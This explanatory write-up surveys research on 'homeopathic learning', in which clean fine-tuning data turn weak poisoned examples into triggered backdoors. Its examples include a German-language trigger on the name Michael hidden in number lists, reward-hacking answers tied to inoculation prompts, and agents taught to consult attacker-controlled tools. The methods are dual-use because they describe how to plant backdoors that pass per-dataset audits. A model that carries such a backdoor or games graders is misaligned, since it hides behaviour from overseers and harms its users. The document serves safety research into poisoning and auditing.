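In nearly all the experiments so far, clean examples weakened a poison's effect, left it unchanged or confined it to prompts with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that do little or nothing alone but create a backdoor when similar clean examples are added. They call this *homeopathic learning*, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Their main experiment builds on an odd way of passing a trait from one model to another.

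### Traits carried by lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy became much more likely to prefer owls, although its training data never mentioned an animal. They call this *subliminal learning*, the first model the *teacher* and the copy the *student*. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

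The effect depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Roughly speaking, whatever makes the teacher favour owls also alters the probabilities it gives to numbers, and training a student with the same starting parameters to match those probabilities can cause the same change in the student.

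*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this change is a shift of the model's activations in a single direction. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations, and training on the lists shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the new preference.

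Subliminal learning usually takes at least 10,000 lists. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, attribute this to noise. A list contains only the numbers the teacher sampled, not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. When the researchers gave the student all the probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the direction almost exactly.

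### German answers for one name

Clarke and colleagues added a trigger to this design. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, instructed to answer only in German. It continued number lists for users who gave their name as Michael. The same model without the instruction wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The training data included only correctly formatted lists of integers, so it contained no German. After ten passes through the data, the researchers asked the student everyday questions, such as a request for a short story, with and without Michael's name.

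A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. In Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, adding clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

With a fixed number of passes, more data also means more gradient steps, so the researchers trained other students for about as long on poison alone:

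| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Gradient steps | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | about 400 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 7,820 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 8,210 | 72% |

Neither longer training nor twenty times more poison could replace the clean lists. The few German answers in the third row also appeared about as often for names the student had never seen as for Michael.

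The researchers then kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned fraction. The rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was zero when all were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the peak came at 35%, so the peak's height and position are uncertain. The same rise and fall appeared with teachers that answered in Spanish or French.

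A student can learn several such backdoors at once. One student learned to answer Wilhelm, Pierre, Carlos, Juma and Dmitri each in a different language. With five common American names instead, it learned only two of the languages.

### Birds, graders and digits

The effect can also occur without subliminal learning. In another experiment's poisoned examples, Michael asks for a bird species and gets an obsolete name from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). In the clean examples, other users get names from the same book that are still in use. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that obsolete names like these could make GPT-4.1 behave like someone from the 19th century.

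After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B and Gemma answered at most 10% of Michael's general questions in a 19th-century manner. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rates to 71.9% and 77.3%. These figures come from a lenient automated judge. A person who checked 220 of the answers it had counted as 19th-century found a consistent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%, and much of the rest contained only archaic fragments. Even if the true rates were half as high, the increase would be large.

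A third experiment tested *inoculation prompting*, a safety technique in which developers take training examples of bad behaviour and add a prompt that openly asks for it. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the request and behave well without it. Here the bad examples were answers that exploited a scoring rule. For instance, when asked for a definition with a high proportion of technical keywords, the assistant just listed keywords. The inoculation prompt stated that only passing the grading script mattered. The clean examples paired an ordinary assistant prompt with Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks.

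Every training set had 970 examples, so the number of training steps was the same in each run. When all of them were poisoned, the student gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. Replacing four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt. The researchers reported each run at its worst point, which inflates the rates slightly, but students trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same measure.

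The last experiment is the easiest to interpret. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never been poisoned, and the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, that figure rose to 60.5%, even though the classifier had seen each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38. When the 9,000 added images were of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the figure was 6.2%.

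When trained on the poison alone, the classifier mostly learned to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7. It gave that label to nearly all patched images of these digits, but also to 83.5% of unpatched ones. The clean images contradicted that rule and left the patch as the best predictor of the label, so the patch began to affect other digits too.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues propose that the same thing happens in language models, and describe it with *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits a line while penalising large coefficients. They score each training example by how much of the trait its source had, with 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. The student fits this score with two contributions, *u* from the task (such as continuing a list) and *w* from the trigger.

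Let *p* be the number of poisoned examples and *m* the number of clean ones. A poisoned example has both features, so its predicted score is *u* + *w*. A clean example has no trigger, and its predicted score is √*q* · *u*, where *q* measures how closely its task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Apart from random noise, the student minimises

*p*(1 − *u* − *w*)² + *qmu*² + *au*² + *cw*²

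The last two terms penalise departures from the original model. They have the same effect as adding *a* examples with the task but no trait and *c* examples with the trigger but no trait. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*. Their reason is that a model represents the task far more strongly than a single name, so it can attach a trait to the task with a smaller change.

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each contribution is zero, which gives two equations:

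*p*(1 − *u* − *w*) = (*a* + *qm*)*u*

*p*(1 − *u* − *w*) = *cw*

The left-hand sides are equal, so *u* = *cw*/(*a* + *qm*). The second equation also gives the part of the score left unexplained, 1 − *u* − *w* = *cw*/*p*. The two contributions and the unexplained part add up to 1:

*w* + *cw*/(*a* + *qm*) + *cw*/*p* = 1

Everyday questions from Michael contain the trigger but not the task, so the share of the trait that they bring out, *L*, is equal to *w*:

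*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

The researchers chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and *q* = 1, the formula gives:

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (*u*) | Attributed to the trigger (*L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, training ties almost the whole trait to the task, so a test with everyday questions cannot detect it. More poison does not help, since *L* stays below *a*/(*a* + *c*), or 0.03, however large *p* is. Clean examples lower *u*, which leaves more of the poisoned examples' score unexplained, and training then raises *w* to make up the difference. As in the two-parameter model, clean examples do not change *w* directly.

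Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of conditioning, an animal that always encounters two cues together may link an outcome mainly to the stronger one. Presenting the stronger cue without the outcome weakens that link, so the link between the other cue and the outcome can grow stronger.

The formula also predicts a peak when the total number of examples is fixed. If *a* is negligible, *L* is largest when 1/*p* + 1/(*qm*) is smallest, which happens when *p* = √*q* · *m*. The best poisoned fraction is then

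√*q* / (1 + √*q*)

The regression gets the shape of the curve right, but with *q* = 1 it puts the peak at 50%, well above the 30% or 35% in the German experiment. A lower *q* moves the peak down, but a peak at 30% would need a *q* of about 0.18, and *q* should be close to 1 because the clean prompts in that experiment were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. The link between *L* and the rate of German answers cannot explain the gap either, because any rate that rises with *L* peaks at the same fraction as *L*.

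The formula fails in other ways too. Gemma did learn the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone when it had 50,000 or more of them. According to the formula, adding more examples of both kinds always strengthens the backdoor. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, 150,000 poisoned and 150,000 clean lists gave a misalignment rate of 26%, compared with 70% for 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists.

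The students' activations give some independent support for the basic idea. The instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's activations by 736 units in one layer. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, prompts from Michael shifted the activations about 100 units in the same direction, and prompts from others shifted them about 50. In a student trained on the mixture, Michael's prompts shifted them 600 units and other people's prompts hardly at all. The researchers made this comparison in only two students.

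### Contrast between clean and poisoned data

If clean data work by separating the trigger from the task, the effect should disappear without a trigger. Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples in nine versions of the German experiment, including some that had reached rates above 90%. None of the students then answered in German.

The clean examples should also need to resemble the poisoned ones. The researchers tested this in the reward-hacking experiment by replacing the clean examples while keeping the poisoned fraction at 20% in every mixture.

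| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 6.0% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

In the German and bird experiments, general instructions alone had no effect, but they did not cancel the effect of suitable clean data either. When general instructions replaced half of the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. In the bird experiment, the closest-matching clean examples, which gave the modern names of the same species, worked best. They produced the 19th-century manner in 60% of Qwen's answers to Michael, compared with 40% for the other names from Audubon's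 book.

### When clean data weaken or narrow a poison

Other studies of similar behaviours found the opposite or something in between. Clarke and colleagues cite 2025 work by their co-author Simon Schrodi, in which subliminal learning almost disappeared when an unbiased teacher wrote a quarter of the data. Ordinary subliminal learning has no trigger, so nothing in a prompt shows which teacher wrote the answer. Clean lists therefore contradict the poisoned ones directly, and the strength of the effect depends on the fraction of data that is poisoned.

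In the Hitler experiment by Betley and colleagues, the 3,000 clean examples narrowed the effect. A model trained on the 90 facts alone took on the persona whether or not the trigger was present.

Clarke and colleagues saw both of these outcomes when they trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. Without clean data or a trigger, the model gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to between 3% and 6%. When the bad examples also had an inoculation prompt, the rate was 49% to 54% with that prompt and 3% to 5% without it. They found no dose at which the bad examples needed clean data to cause misalignment.

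These cases probably differ in how far the effect of the poison alone generalises beyond its own task. Bad financial advice makes a model misaligned in general, so a test on other subjects detects the misalignment straight away, and clean data can only dilute it or tie it to a trigger. Training on the German number lists seems to tie the trait to the task of continuing lists. Clean data then make the trait visible in other tasks by tying it to the trigger instead.

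### Inoculation prompts as triggers

The reward-hacking result points to a weakness in inoculation prompting. If developers add the prompt to bad examples but not to similar good ones, the contrast turns the prompt into a trigger for the bad behaviour.

Without clean examples for contrast, the meaning of the prompt seems to matter a great deal. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that prompts describing the bad behaviour prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a meaningless marker and a prompt that only mentioned writing code did not. In the financial-advice experiment, however, a meaningless tag worked once the data included clean examples without it. Misalignment was about 40% with the tag and at most 3.6% without. Contrast may therefore have the same effect as a meaningful description, although the two experiments used different data.

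Models differ in how closely a later prompt must resemble the inoculation prompt to trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated their Hitler-persona model with a request to answer as a well-known 20th-century person might. With that prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler 90% of the time. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped this, but paraphrases with the same meaning still worked. Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking student was less selective. It gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time under a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not describe cheating.

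*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to find such prompts. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the inoculation prompt, the more of the suppressed behaviour came back. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the technique during midtraining, with an invented word as the cue. Prompts that hinted at the cue without containing the word still raised misalignment. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible remedy, which is to train the model further so that it answers as it would without the inoculation prompt even when that prompt is present.

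### Minimum counts, batches and optimisers

Even with unlimited clean data, *L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*p*), so the regression predicts that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues found such a minimum when they trained Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean lists. The model did not learn the backdoor from 400 poisoned lists. At the end of training, it answered Michael in German 18% of the time with 500 poisoned lists, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500.

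This minimum depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 16, 32 or 64, no student learned the backdoor. With batches of 256, which held 1.3 poisoned lists on average, all three students showed at least a trace of it. Souly and colleagues had found, by contrast, that ordinary backdoors needed more poisoned examples when those examples were concentrated in fewer batches.

Adding enough clean data can also weaken the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, the rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate did not collapse even with 400,000 clean ones. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor made up a much smaller fraction of the pretraining data. Nobody has tested whether homeopathic learning can happen at such low densities, or in pretraining at all.

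The training method matters as well. Most of these experiments trained only LoRA's small set of added weights, using AdamW, an *optimiser* (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) that adjusts the step size for each parameter. With plain gradient descent, the German backdoor never appeared, though Clarke and colleagues caution that those runs may have been too short. Blank and colleagues had found that ordinary subliminal learning also failed with plain gradient descent. They traced the failure to a few parameters with very large gradients, which mask the weak signal unless the optimiser scales them down.

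Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from LoRA itself, since it disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights. The German backdoor appeared in all nine of Gemma's full fine-tuning runs, which counts against that view. But it later vanished completely in six of them, whereas it persisted in all nine comparable LoRA runs. Full fine-tuning used a lower learning rate, so the comparison is not exact.

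Apart from the digit classifier, all the evidence for homeopathic learning comes from two language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data the researchers built for the purpose. No one knows how often ordinary training data have the right structure.

### Auditing one part of a mixture

A developer who receives a dataset from an outside supplier can read it, or train a model on it and test the result. The 5,000 German-teacher lists would pass both checks. They contain only numbers, and Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not reliably detect hidden traits in such data. A model trained on these lists alone never answers in German. The clean lists would also pass. The backdoor comes from the difference between the two sets, so testing each one separately cannot rule it out. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would also miss it if no test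 prompt mentioned Michael.

This could happen without an attacker. Some developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if the model that supplies the legal answers has an unwanted trait, legal questions could become the trigger for it, while the other models' outputs provide the contrast.

They propose removing features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing the data, but have not tested this. Removing the names did eliminate the German backdoor, but a developer would not normally know which feature to remove, and could not remove a subject such as law. An auditor could also mix a suspect dataset with clean examples of the same kind before training a test model. In Gemma, even lists of random integers worked as clean data, with German rates of 38% to 46%, but in Qwen they had no consistent effect.

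Comparing datasets may help to find the trait itself. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note that tracing a behaviour to particular documents is much harder when the signal is spread across a dataset. They report a method that identified a hidden trait without a description of it, in a test that used data from both a poisoned and a clean teacher.

An audit can also miss a backdoor by coming too early. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning to teach agents to consult a tool that an attacker controlled. Immediately after fine-tuning, the agents consulted it at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning with unaltered data and rewards then raised this rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the tool gave correct answers and consulting it earned a higher reward.
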